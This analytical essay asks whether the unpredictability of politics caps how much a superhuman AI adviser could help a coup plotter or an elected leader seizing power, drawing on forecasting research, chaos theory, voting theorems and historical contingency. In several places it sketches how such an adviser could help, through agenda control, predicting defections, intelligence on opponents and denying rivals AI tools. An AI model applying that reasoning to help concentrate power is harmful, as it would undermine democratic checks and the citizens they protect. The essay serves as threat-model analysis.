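# Whether the unpredictability of politics limits what a superhuman strategist could do for a would-be autocrat

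## The argument that unpredictability limits strategic intelligence

Political forecasting means assigning probabilities to events such as elections, wars, coups and the fall of governments. Its long-range record is poor. Some writers therefore make the ceiling argument about artificial intelligence (AI), which is that if nobody can predict politics far ahead, even a planner much more intelligent than any human would gain little advantage from its intelligence.

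In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* lists, among the essay's troubling ideas, authoritarians who use the technology to seize power and a "Virtual Bismarck", named after the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman famous for his diplomacy. A would-be autocrat with such an adviser might be an officer planning a coup, or an elected leader attempting a takeover from within office by gradually removing checks on his power. If nobody can foresee politics far ahead, how much could the adviser add to his chances?

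According to the ceiling argument, a superhuman strategist could not do much for a would-be autocrat because politics is too unpredictable. Most people who make the argument state it loosely, but it seems to need four premises, which rely on two terms. The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, used as the simplest forecast. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast can still be more accurate than the base rate.

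Premise 1: Beyond some horizon, no forecaster can beat base rates on political outcomes.

Premise 2: The best humans are already near that limit.

Premise 3: Strategic advantage depends on foreseeing outcomes beyond the horizon.

Premise 4: Small advantages within the horizon do not add up to a decisive one.

Conclusion: Even a far superhuman adviser would add little to a bid for power.

The argument needs all four premises unless the third is read strictly, to mean that strategic advantage depends wholly on events beyond the horizon. On that reading, the first and third premises are enough, because the adviser cannot foresee anything that matters. But the strict reading is hard to accept, because a coup plotter gains a good deal from knowing a few hours ahead which regiment will stay in its barracks. If short-range foresight helps, the argument also requires that the best humans be close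 to the limit, so that the adviser's short-range advantage is small, and that small advantages fail to accumulate. If people are far from the limit, the adviser's short-range advantage could be large, and it would matter even if small advantages do not accumulate.

The reasoning behind the first premise is older than today's AI systems. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a review of what might limit superhuman AI, quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence on how a forecast decays. The cost of simulating a complicated system exactly grows exponentially, so a forecaster has to simplify. Simplifying introduces errors, and the errors pile up as the forecast reaches further forward, until they swamp it. "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates," Lawrence writes. Sotala adds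 that for many kinds of prediction a longer window takes exponentially more measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra month of foresight takes twice as many observations. A planner with a thousand times its rival's data would then see about ten months further, and one with a million times the data about twenty. An enormous difference in resources shrinks to a modest difference in range. (Whether ten months is modest depends, of course, on what one means to do with them.)

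### Barak and Edelman's version

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied this reasoning to power. They were answering the fear that AI systems with goals of their own could outwit humanity and take control. Although they wrote when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the prominent examples of AI, they assumed that future systems would far surpass people in many fields and could even devise strategies and carry them out over years. But they denied that AI would be much better than people at such long-term strategy.

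The argument's central claim is that there are "diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons". An accompanying sketch, described as a cartoon and not based on plotted data, shows how the ability (skill, computing power and data) needed to predict an event about as well as possible changes with how far off the event is. In the sketch, more distant events take more ability to predict, and more uncertainty remains however able the forecaster is. Beyond some finite horizon, events are no longer predictable, and the best available forecast is a simple rule of thumb that anyone of moderate skill can apply.

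On this argument, skill helps most with forecasts over intermediate periods. Almost anyone can predict whether an imaginary country's prime minister will still be in office tomorrow. Someone who knows the factions and counts the votes will do much better than someone who doesn't at predicting whether her coalition will survive the budget vote in three months. If the argument is right, a scholar and a passer-by asked whether the country will be a democracy in forty years should both just look up how often democracies last that long. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopeless and concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" between them. They also note that elaborate weather models beat simple ones over short periods but then lose their advantage, and they think economic forecasting looks similar.

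They therefore think elaborate strategy is overrated. They call it "three-dimensional chess", meaning a plan that makes sense only because of a long tree of moves and countermoves, as when a chess engine gives up its queen for a gain many moves later. Chess has fixed rules and no accidents. When other people's reactions are hard to predict, a plan that works only if a dozen guesses in a row are correct is a bad plan, and a more intelligent planner would know not to rely on it.

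Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled by later occupation. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, economists about 1, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. The leaders' scores are well below what Barak and Edelman would expect if handling information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries. In that case, they reason, leaders would come from the top tenth of a per cent, around 3 standard deviations above the average.

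The Swedish scores are probably the weakest part of the case. They show how intelligent the people who get the job are, but not how much better a more intelligent person would do it, and voters and party committees choose for many reasons besides intelligence. Barak and Edelman have a reply for companies, which would presumably have hired more intelligent chief executives by now if it were profitable, given how much they pay them, but there is no equally obvious reply for mayors. The data also include nobody far outside the human range, where the adviser is supposed to be. And each person in the data had to supply both the analysis and the other qualities a politician needs, whereas an autocrat could bring the nerve, the charm and the loyal following and leave the analysis to the machine. Even if analysis never made anyone president, it could still be very useful to a sitting president.

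Barak and Edelman mention human misuse of AI, including better surveillance for repressive regimes, as a real risk but set it aside. Their claim about prediction still applies to a would-be autocrat. If events ten years away are hard to predict, an AI planning on his behalf would have as much trouble predicting them as one pursuing its own goals.

Barak and Edelman's reassurance applies less well to a would-be autocrat. They consider a contest between an AI with long-term plans and humans who have "short-term" AI, meaning systems that do work people can judge on delivery, such as writing software. The humans hold their own because they have good tools too, but an autocrat's opponents may not. A government that controls access to the best systems could deny them to the opposition. It would then gain from short-term AI, where Barak and Edelman expect the vast majority of AI's power to lie.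 In that situation, the autocrat can win with little or no foresight.

Their essay also stops short of the full ceiling argument, which holds that the best humans are near the limit at every range. They expect AI to do far better than people on tasks with a moderate horizon, and they allow that an AI engineer may well dominate a human one who works without AI tools. Their version therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that strategic advantage lies beyond the horizon. They support it by classing the leadership of a company or a country as long-term work, whose success nobody can judge with confidence until the strategy has run its course. Some of a ruler's work fits that description, but some of it is short-term, such as counting the votes for next week's emergency decree.

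### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether people are near the limit requires a way to score forecasts. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

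In an imaginary set of a hundred governments, ten fell within the year. Twenty of the hundred looked shaky in January, and eight of those fell. Of the eighty that looked solid, two fell. Three forecasters made their predictions in January.

| Forecaster | Forecast for each shaky government | Forecast for each solid government | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
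| Careful | 40% | 2.5% | 0.0675 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0% | 0.118 |

The first forecaster knows only that about one government in ten falls each year. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, which means that events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. But they have no discrimination, because she gives every government the same probability. The careful forecaster's predictions have both qualities. She separates shaky governments from solid ones, and her percentages match how often governments in each group fall. The overconfident forecaster separates them just as well, but he scores worse than the first forecaster because he is poorly calibrated. Only 40% of the governments he gave a 90% chance of falling actually fell.

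For events as rare as coups, a good score can therefore mean little until one compares it with the score from always predicting the base rate. If only one government in a hundred fell each year, a person who said 1% for every country would score about 0.01, where 0 is perfect, without any insight into which governments were likely to fall.

Some authors use a scale that doubles the scores in the table. They add the squared errors for both "it happens" and "it does not", so scores run from 0 to 2 and a fifty-fifty guess earns 0.5. In the revised manuscript of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses this larger scale for superforecasters, people whose forecasts ranked among the best in large forecasting tournaments. He reports that they scored 0.25 at the end of a tournament's first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. These scores are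 equivalent to 0.125 and 0.185 on the table's scale.

### What a low ceiling does and does not imply

Go back to the careful forecaster and her twenty shaky governments. She gave each of them 40%. Could anyone have done better?

That depends on why some fell and others did not. Perhaps a general in each country decided the outcome and did not make up his mind until the night itself. The uncertainty was then irreducible, because nothing anyone could have found out in January would have removed it. Or perhaps officers in eight of the twenty capitals had already agreed on a date, and someone who had read their messages could have forecast 100% for those eight and 0% for the other twelve. The uncertainty was then reducible, because better data, models or reasoning would have removed it. The careful forecaster's score is 0.0675 in both cases, so we cannot tell from her record alone which one is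 true.

What is "obtainable" depends on who is looking, since a government with informers and wiretaps can learn things that a newspaper reader cannot. It also changes as knowledge improves. Sotala gives the example of weather forecasting, which relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until modern meteorology found signs that forecasters could use. Much of the weather's apparent randomness had been ignorance. He suspects that predicting individual people may go the same way, and notes that software using Facebook "likes" had already produced personality profiles slightly more accurate than those made by people's friends. Such predictions could help an autocrat who wants to know which judge will give way, even if the next decade remained as hard to predict as ever.

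A task has a low ceiling if even the best possible forecast leaves a lot uncertain. This is different from saying that humans already do the task about as well as anyone could. Noughts and crosses has a high ceiling, since perfect play is possible, and an attentive adult already achieves it. Guessing a fair coin has a very low ceiling, and everybody already reaches it. Neither task has any headroom, which is the gap between the best present forecasters and the best possible forecasts. But a task can have a low ceiling and still have plenty of headroom.

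The base rate alone scored 0.090 on the hundred governments, and the careful forecaster scored 0.0675. If the best possible score is 0.065, she has made nine-tenths of the possible improvement, and a superhuman forecaster could add almost nothing. If the best possible score is 0.030, she has made a bit more than a third of it. Plenty of governments would still surprise a forecaster who scored 0.030, but that forecaster would know a great deal that she does not. The ceiling argument holds only in something like the first case. Politics is full of surprises in both cases, so pointing that out does not establish the first.

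The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala reviews, go further than this for long-range political forecasts. Tetlock had found over many years that experienced experts were no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, not because the experts lack ability. Their conclusion would strongly support the first premise, but Tetlock's finding isn't enough to establish it. On Kahneman and Klein's own account, people develop skill only when the subject contains stable regularities and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Someone who forecasts five years ahead waits five years to find out whether the forecast was right, and gets only a handful of rounds in a career. Experts would fail under those conditions even if there were regularities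 to find. A machine that could train on centuries of past cases could get more practice and faster feedback, though only from what the historical record preserves.

Kahneman and Klein also describe activities that cause trouble for the third premise. They say poker and warfare are both "highly valid and substantially uncertain". They call an activity valid when there are stable links between the signs a player can read, or the moves he can make, and what follows. Nobody can say who will win the next hand of poker, but good players still win more money than bad ones. If bids for power are more like poker than like guessing coin flips, they can be hard to predict and still greatly reward skill.

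Sotala himself disputes the second premise, pointing out that prediction can have limits without people being anywhere near them. His best evidence is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Ordinary human skill thus roughly tripled how far ahead people could predict with a given accuracy. He doubts the superforecasters did this by weighing vastly more factors, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions at once. He cites work by Klein, according to which human mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps, and a machine could handle far more.

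The superforecasters' results show that most people were well short of the limit on prediction, but superforecasters themselves may already be close to it. The results also don't extend very much how far ahead people can forecast. Sotala also reports, from Tetlock, that forecasts of world events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and fall towards chance at three to five years, and going from 100 days to 300 still leaves a forecaster within the first year. The argument from mental simulation is even weaker, because a model with a thousand causes is no better than the information it has about them.

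Sotala seems to have become more cautious as he revised. In the abstract of the 2016 preprint, he wrote that limited predictability does little in practice to limit what AI could do. In the revised abstract, he drops that sentence and says only that the limits are very real and that AI could probably still improve substantially on human intelligence, which is as much as his evidence supports.

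## Whether political systems are chaotic

Neil Lawrence warns that the errors in a forecast pile up until they swamp it, which is exactly what the mathematics of chaos describes. Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Motion is deterministic if the present state fixes everything that follows, and bounded if it stays within limits, as a party's share of the vote must. If politics is chaotic, the first premise of the ceiling argument needs little further support, because every detailed forecast has a horizon that extra intelligence extends only slowly.

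The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) treats the logistic map as a model chaotic system. The map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next number by the rule αx(1 − x), where α is a constant between 1 and 4. With α set to 4, runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are still close after three steps, at 0.994 and 0.996, but after eight steps they are at 0.45 and 0.72. With α set to 2, both runs settle at 0.5. The same equation can be chaotic or stable depending on α, which is a reason to doubt any flat statement that politics is chaotic or that it isn't.

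The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow. An initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after a time t, so errors grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error as large as Δ. Her forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A strategist might estimate what share of an army would obey the president. If her errors double every month, the growth rate λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. If she starts with an error of 1% and the forecast becomes useless at 50%, the error has to grow fiftyfold, which takes 5.6 months. If her initial measurement is a thousand times more accurate, the error has to grow 50,000-fold, which takes 15.6 months, only ten months longer.

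In the formula, the size of the returns depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow. If errors doubled every day, the same improvement would extend the forecast by ten days; if they doubled every year, it would extend it by ten years, which is longer than any coup plotter needs. Using the formula to argue that a superhuman adviser would be of little help therefore requires a credible value of λ for politics, and nobody seems to have one.

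*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper about superhuman AI, works through a numerical example with a similar equation. Someone who knows an object's starting position to within an angstrom, about the width of an atom, can forecast its movement for 49 seconds. Knowing the position a million times more accurately extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Knowing it to within the Planck length, which the paper takes as the physical limit of measurement, extends the forecast to about three times the original 49 seconds. The paper infers that exponential increases in knowledge may bring only linear increases in foresight, and that superintelligent machines may therefore be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

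The claim about linear foresight is right for the equation, but the conclusion about people doesn't follow, because the calculation starts with a forecaster who already has the correct equation and measures to the width of an atom. Political forecasters have neither advantage. In the formula, each doubling of accuracy extends the forecast by the same number of months, and a forecaster who starts out less accurate has more doublings still to gain.

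The paper's own chess experiment shows how easily one can mistake a program's limit for the limit of the game. Stockfish, a chess program, chose moves in 100 half-finished games. It was as likely to pick the best move after searching about eight million positions as after about a billion. But the experiment defined the best move as the one Stockfish itself preferred after a longer search. The same paper reports that AlphaZero, a neural-network program from DeepMind, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, which shows that much better play was possible even though extra searching had stopped helping Stockfish.

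### Heninger and Johnson's ceilings

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a more careful case for a ceiling in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They consider an intelligence with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. It still has to measure the world with instruments of finite precision and reason with theories that leave things out. Even if it removed those errors, quantum mechanics would leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. A chaotic system amplifies whatever uncertainty remains, and once that has grown to everyday size, no amount of thinking can recover the lost information. They argue that intelligence becomes much less useful without predictions to base plans on. Their familiar example is the weather, where simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

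Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly the path of a pinball becomes unpredictable. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after twelve bounces. By the same arithmetic, a player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely would let the player predict another eight or nine.

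Heninger and Johnson concede that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion are often predictable even when its details are not, and they think a superintelligence could predict those statistics better than people do. Someone who has watched a thousand pinball games can say how long they usually last, even though nobody can predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces. This matters for politics because a plotter may need only the statistics. If his adviser can tell him that about three in ten colonels will change sides under certain conditions, he can approach enough colonels to get the support he needs without knowing which ones will come over.

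Forecasters can't always rely on the statistics of a chaotic system, according to Heninger and Johnson. If the chaos is non-stationary, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. If it is multistable, the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. A few statistical patterns may survive in either case. If politics is like this, past frequencies of coups and revolutions would be a poor guide to future ones, which would hurt the adviser but also everyone else who relies on base rates.

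Errors also grow unevenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a system in which the uncertainty grows fourfold, then threefold, then shrinks to a third of its size, then grows fourfold and finally twofold. The uncertainty doubles on average, reaching 32 times its original size after five steps, but the forecast improves during the third. Even chaotic systems have regions where prediction is good. A planner who could recognise a predictable period in politics would know whether to commit himself or wait.

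Critics of the argument have mostly attacked the inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill. A LessWrong commenter on Heninger's essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that it shows no limit on how well anyone can play, since it describes the ball without a player. Another commenter, responding to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, points out that experts keep the ball where they can control it. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, doesn't endorse a low limit on leadership skill either. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. But it rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because a reduced advantage may still be well above zero.

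*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning useless, human planning would be useless too, since people also plan in a chaotic world, and it plainly isn't. To put the ceiling just above human ability, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. That is the second premise of the ceiling argument, and the mathematics of chaos doesn't support it.

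### Chaotic models of arms races, power and games

All this assumes that politics is chaotic. Most political research on that question concerns arms races. Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described an arms race with a pair of equations in which each country's military spending responds to its rival's. In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed a non-linear version, similar to the logistic map. Depending on the model's settings, spending can settle at a steady level, swing between fixed levels or become chaotic. Saperstein suggested that war breaks out when an arms race stops being predictable.

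Saperstein applied his model to data from two-year periods before the Second World War, as Faber and Koppelaar (1995) describe in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*. He used twelve equations for the spending of France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other. Ten were stable. The equation for Soviet spending in response to Italy's swung between fixed levels, and only the one for Soviet spending in response to Germany's was chaotic. Each equation was fitted to only two observations, which left no data to test it. Faber and Koppelaar conclude that the reliability of the estimates "tends to zero", and note that Saperstein never tested whether wars follow chaotic arms races more often than stable ones. When the Los Angeles Times interviewed him for *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?*, he was trying to improve the model and find better data, which he called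 hard to get and hard to interpret.

Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, refined Saperstein's variables and ran simulations. According to Faber and Koppelaar, chaos set in more abruptly in these simulations, and at lower parameter settings, than in a simpler model where spending depends only on its own past. This finding is only about the equations, because Grossmann and Mayer-Kress did not test the model against actual budgets and left open how closely it matches real arms races. Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998) reported another set of chaotic equations, by Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono of Chuo University.

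In *A Chaotic Model of Power Concentration in the International System* (1993), Diana Richards compared a chaotic model with long-run data on how far a few leading states held most of the power, and argued that chaos describes the data. This is the strongest of the political cases because it begins with real historical data. But a good match shows only that chaos could have produced the data, and a process with random shocks might have produced them too. The subject is also only distantly related to a bid for power, since the balance among great powers could be chaotic over centuries while the loyalty of one country's officers was quite predictable over a month.

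The most relevant model for a strategist comes from *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011), which simulates two players repeatedly playing a game that is too complicated to solve. Each player has 50 possible moves, with payoffs drawn at random. The players learn by a simple rule, choosing a move more often if it would have done well against the opponent's past play. Galla and Farmer varied how quickly the players forget and the degree to which one player's gain is the other's loss.

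In some of the simulated games both players settled on a fixed strategy, in others their strategies cycled, and in many their strategies varied chaotically for as long as the simulation ran. Chaos was typical when the players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. Play tended to settle when memories were short and the game was close to zero-sum, meaning one side wins what the other loses. Later work suggests that the learning rule matters in other games too. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022), which covers games where an option gets worse as more people choose it, faster forgetting tended to reduce chaotic play to, at most, a swing between two states. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) models the same kind of learning in larger groups.

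Galla and Farmer found chaos only in simulations. When they compared their learning rule with experiments on people, its settings were roughly within the human range, perhaps near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used games with few moves, so they can't show that people would behave chaotically in a game with fifty moves.

Even if the result carries over to politics, it wouldn't severely limit what the adviser could do. A fight between two rivals for one presidency is nearly zero-sum, and in the model such games are the most likely to settle, at least if memories are short. Bargaining among a dozen parties is more likely to be chaotic. Galla and Farmer also say that a careful observer could exploit an opponent whose play moves in a cycle or in fairly simple chaos. The observer would need an impossible amount of data only if the chaos involved many dimensions, and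 they conjecture that no method of learning from past play would help in that case. But secret police can find out what the opposition plans to do next by reading its messages, without relying on past play.

### Why political records rarely settle the matter

To measure λ directly, one would find two moments when a system was in nearly the same state and see how fast the two histories diverged. There are few such pairs in political history. A country that resembles France in 1789 in some respects differs from it in many others. The more variables it takes to describe the state, the longer one has to wait for a near-repeat, and the data required soon exceed what any archive holds. An annual series covering five centuries has only 500 observations.

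The data are also noisy. Faber and Koppelaar explain that if a simple deterministic rule governs a series, plotting each value against the previous one gives points on a clean curve. Random shocks and measurement errors scatter the points until it is hard to tell whether there was a curve. Governments disguise their military budgets, and estimates of an opposition's strength are even less reliable. Looking for exponential growth in the errors doesn't solve the problem, because an exponential curve can be fitted to almost any growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against inferring chaos from overly simple tests that find such growth in noisy data.

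A Lyapunov exponent is an average over a long run of a system whose rules stay the same. Mass suffrage, the telegraph and nuclear weapons each changed how one political event leads to another, so a political record long enough to calculate that average probably covers several different systems.

Chaos is hard to identify even in subjects with much better data than politics. Researchers can record a brain's electrical activity thousands of times a second for hours, yet according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), they still disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or a kind of noise. Chaos and noise are also hard to separate in financial markets, which produce prices all day, partly because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. AI Impacts claims little expertise about whole societies and finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour plausible there. Its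 clearest example of chaos arising between people is road traffic.

### Randomness, complexity and voting cycles

Since the evidence is so thin, many people who call politics chaotic probably mean something else, often that it is random. Randomness and chaos may look identical to someone reading a newspaper, but they differ in how much better information helps a planner. Better knowledge of the starting state always lets the planner forecast a chaotic system somewhat further ahead, but it doesn't help at all in predicting the future toss of a fair coin. But random shocks can spoil a forecast more slowly than chaos does. When independent shocks add up month by month, as in a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so it doubles only when the elapsed time quadruples. A random political system could therefore be predictable further ahead than a chaotic one.

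By "chaotic", other writers mean that politics is complex, with a great many people and institutions affecting one another. A system can be complex without being chaotic, and the logistic map is chaotic even though it has only one variable. Complex systems can also have very regular statistics. Richardson found that wars follow a power law, with many small wars, fewer large ones and a tiny number of enormous ones. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001) reproduces this pattern in a computer model of states that fight and grow. The model draws on the physics of sandpiles, where one more grain may move nothing or start an avalanche. The pattern makes it hard to guess how large the next war will be, but it lets a forecaster estimate how often very large wars occur.

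A third source of confusion is a voting theorem that Richard McKelvey proved in 1976, often called the chaos theorem by political scientists. Suppose voters choose by majority among policies that differ in two or more respects, and no policy beats all the others. Then, apart from special cases, some series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even one that almost everybody dislikes.

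In a small example, three factions with equal votes share 100 government posts, and each votes for any proposal that gives it more posts than it has now. They start with 34, 33 and 33. The leader of the first faction controls the agenda and proposes a division of 0, 50 and 50, which the second and third factions pass. He then proposes 49, 0 and 51, which the first and third pass. Finally he proposes 99, 1 and 0, which the first and second pass. In three votes, each with a two-thirds majority, his faction has gone from about a third of the posts to nearly all of them.

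Anyone who knows the order of the votes can easily predict the outcome here. No small error has grown, and λ is irrelevant. Real factions look ahead, though, and the second one should have seen what was coming. McKelvey's theorem shows that majority rule may have no stable outcome, which is a reason to expect surprises if nobody controls the agenda, but a great opportunity for anyone who does. Citing the theorem as proof that strategists can't achieve much in politics therefore gets its implication almost backwards.

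### What can be claimed without proof of chaos

A weaker version of the ceiling argument does not require proof that politics is chaotic. Wherever errors multiply as a forecast reaches further ahead, better information brings diminishing returns, whatever the cause of the errors' growth. This rules out the most extravagant stories about superhuman planners. AI Impacts describes one in which a machine says something that changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with someone building machinery able to kill everybody. Such a plan needs every step to work, and something nobody could have predicted will almost certainly disrupt one of them. Few plans for taking over a government are so delicate, and a plotter can check on his colonels every week and correct his mistakes.

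The weaker version does not show how near people are to the limit. Sotala's comparison of superforecasters at 300 days with other forecasters at 100 days allows a rough check. If errors doubled every month and the whole difference came from knowing the starting state better, the superforecasters' information would have to have been almost a hundred times more precise than everyone else's. That is hard to believe of people who spent a few hours a day on their forecasts. Either political errors grow more slowly than that, or the superforecasters got most of their advantage from reasoning better about much the same facts. The horizon formula leaves out gains from better reasoning because it assumes that the forecaster already understands how the system works.

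A better understanding of politics may not steadily improve forecasts, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, improving a non-linear model can make its forecasts worse, because even a small change to such a model can alter its behaviour disproportionately. An adviser with a much better theory of politics would still have to test it against events, and might find that it had to improve a good deal more before it was useful.

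## Small causes and large political outcomes

Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics, but many trivial events seem to have had large effects. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler cut short a speech in a Munich beer hall because fog had ruled out flying and he had to catch a train. Thirteen minutes after he left, a bomb exploded behind where he had been standing, and it would probably have killed him if the weather had been clear and he had stayed longer.

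A large outcome is contingent when it depends on a small event that could easily have gone otherwise. Contingency does not prove that politics is unpredictable, because the small event may have been foreseeable. It therefore does not by itself support the first premise of the ceiling argument.

*Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), by the philosopher of biology John Beatty, examines Stephen Jay Gould's claim that evolution would turn out differently if it ran again from the start. Beatty found that Gould used "contingency" in two senses. Sometimes Gould meant that a later outcome depended on a particular earlier event. At other times he meant that the earlier state of affairs left several futures open, so nobody could have predicted which would follow.

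"Contingent" can mean that an outcome depends on a small event or that it is hard to predict, and an outcome can be contingent in one sense but not the other. A minister might lose her seat because a clerk misfiled her nomination papers, but anyone who checked the file could have predicted it. A coup plotted in perfect secrecy by an entire high command will surprise the public, but no small event would have stopped it. From here on, "contingent" means only that an outcome depends on a small event.

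Yemima Ben-Menahem's *Historical Contingency* (1997) treats this kind of dependence as a matter of degree. An outcome is contingent to the extent that small earlier changes would have altered it, and necessary to the extent that many different starting points would have led to it anyway. The degree depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. The war that began in August 1914 may have depended on the murder in Sarajevo, but a war between great powers at some point before 1925 may not have.

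Historians' standard example comes from a contest for sole power. Mark Antony, who ruled the eastern half of the Roman world, allied himself with Cleopatra of Egypt and lost the battle of Actium to his rival Octavian, who became the first emperor. Blaise Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the whole face of the earth would have been different. J. B. Bury took up the remark in his essay *Cleopatra's Nose* (1916), arguing that chance in history is the meeting of independent chains of causes. One chain produced Cleopatra's looks and another made Antony master of the East, but neither explains why they met. Bury thought such coincidences had changed history, though he expected them to matter less as civilisation advanced.

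E. H. Carr argued in *What Is History?* (1961) that accidents have effects but that historians can learn nothing general from them. He imagined a man called Robinson who crosses the road at a blind corner to buy cigarettes and is killed by a drunk driver whose car has bad brakes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked, but Carr thought that anyone who wants to prevent other deaths should look at drunk driving, bad brakes and blind corners.

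Carr's test suits a historian looking for lessons better than a strategist, who has one rival to beat and cares about that rival's peculiarities. Carr also observed that men's infatuation with beautiful women is one of the most regular patterns in history. An adviser to Octavian who knew Antony's habits might have judged the affair likely. So even if Rome's future did depend on Cleopatra's beauty, it was not necessarily unpredictable.

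### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Stories like these can't establish what would have happened otherwise. The economists Jones and Olken got closer to an answer in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Comparing murdered leaders with all other leaders would be misleading, because assassins tend to strike in countries that are already unstable. But whether a leader who is shot at survives is mostly luck, so the survivors' countries give a fair idea of what would have happened if the dead leaders had lived.

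Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison excludes plots in which no weapon was used. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on a country's institutions. A leader's death tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that it shortened large ones. Jones and Olken conclude that "small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history".

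This is better evidence of contingency than anecdotes are, though 13 points is a limited effect. It is a net figure, so some deaths may have helped democracy and others hurt it, but most autocracies evidently did not depend that heavily on one man's survival. We can't tell from the comparison alone whether the deaths opened regimes up or the failed attempts led frightened rulers to close them further.

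An accident to the leader changes little in a democracy, where rules provide for a successor. A leader who removes those rules while attempting a takeover from within office makes his project depend more on his own luck. No adviser can predict whether an assassin's bullet will hit him, but an adviser could reduce the risk by telling him to stop publishing his schedule.

### Two thousand votes in Palm Beach County

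Florida decided the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush beat Al Gore there by 537 votes out of nearly six million. In Palm Beach County, the supervisor of elections had listed the presidential candidates on two facing pages to make the type larger, with a single column of punch holes between them. Bush was listed first on the left-hand page, and the first hole was for him. Gore was listed second on that page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party, who was listed first on the right-hand page. A Gore supporter who read only the left-hand page could easily punch the second hole and vote for Buchanan.

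Many voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, said they had voted for Buchanan by mistake in the 2000 presidential election when they meant to vote for Gore. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues, 2001) estimates how many did. Its best evidence comes from the county's absentee voters, who used a ballot with an ordinary layout. Among people who chose the Democratic candidate for the Senate, 10 in 1,000 election-day voters voted for Buchanan, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 absentee voters. The difference is about 8.5 per 1,000. Some 270,000 people voted for the Democratic Senate candidate on election day, so about 2,300 of them voted for Buchanan by mistake. Since nine-tenths of the comparable absentee voters chose Gore, at least 2,000 of the mistakes cost him a vote.

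Of the 3,053 American counties that Wand and colleagues examined, Palm Beach had the most abnormal excess of Buchanan votes. They ruled out fairly convincingly the suggestion by Bush's campaign strategist that Buchanan was simply popular there. If he had been, he would also have done well among absentee voters and in precincts that liked other Reform candidates, but his extra votes came from Democratic precincts on election day.

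So the choice of a president probably did depend on the layout of one county's ballot. It also depended on many other things, because the margin was so small that a shift of a few hundred votes could have changed the winner. The *Miami Herald* inspected the state's disputed ballots and found that Gore would have won by 332 or 242 votes under two counting standards, and Bush by 407 or 152 under two others.

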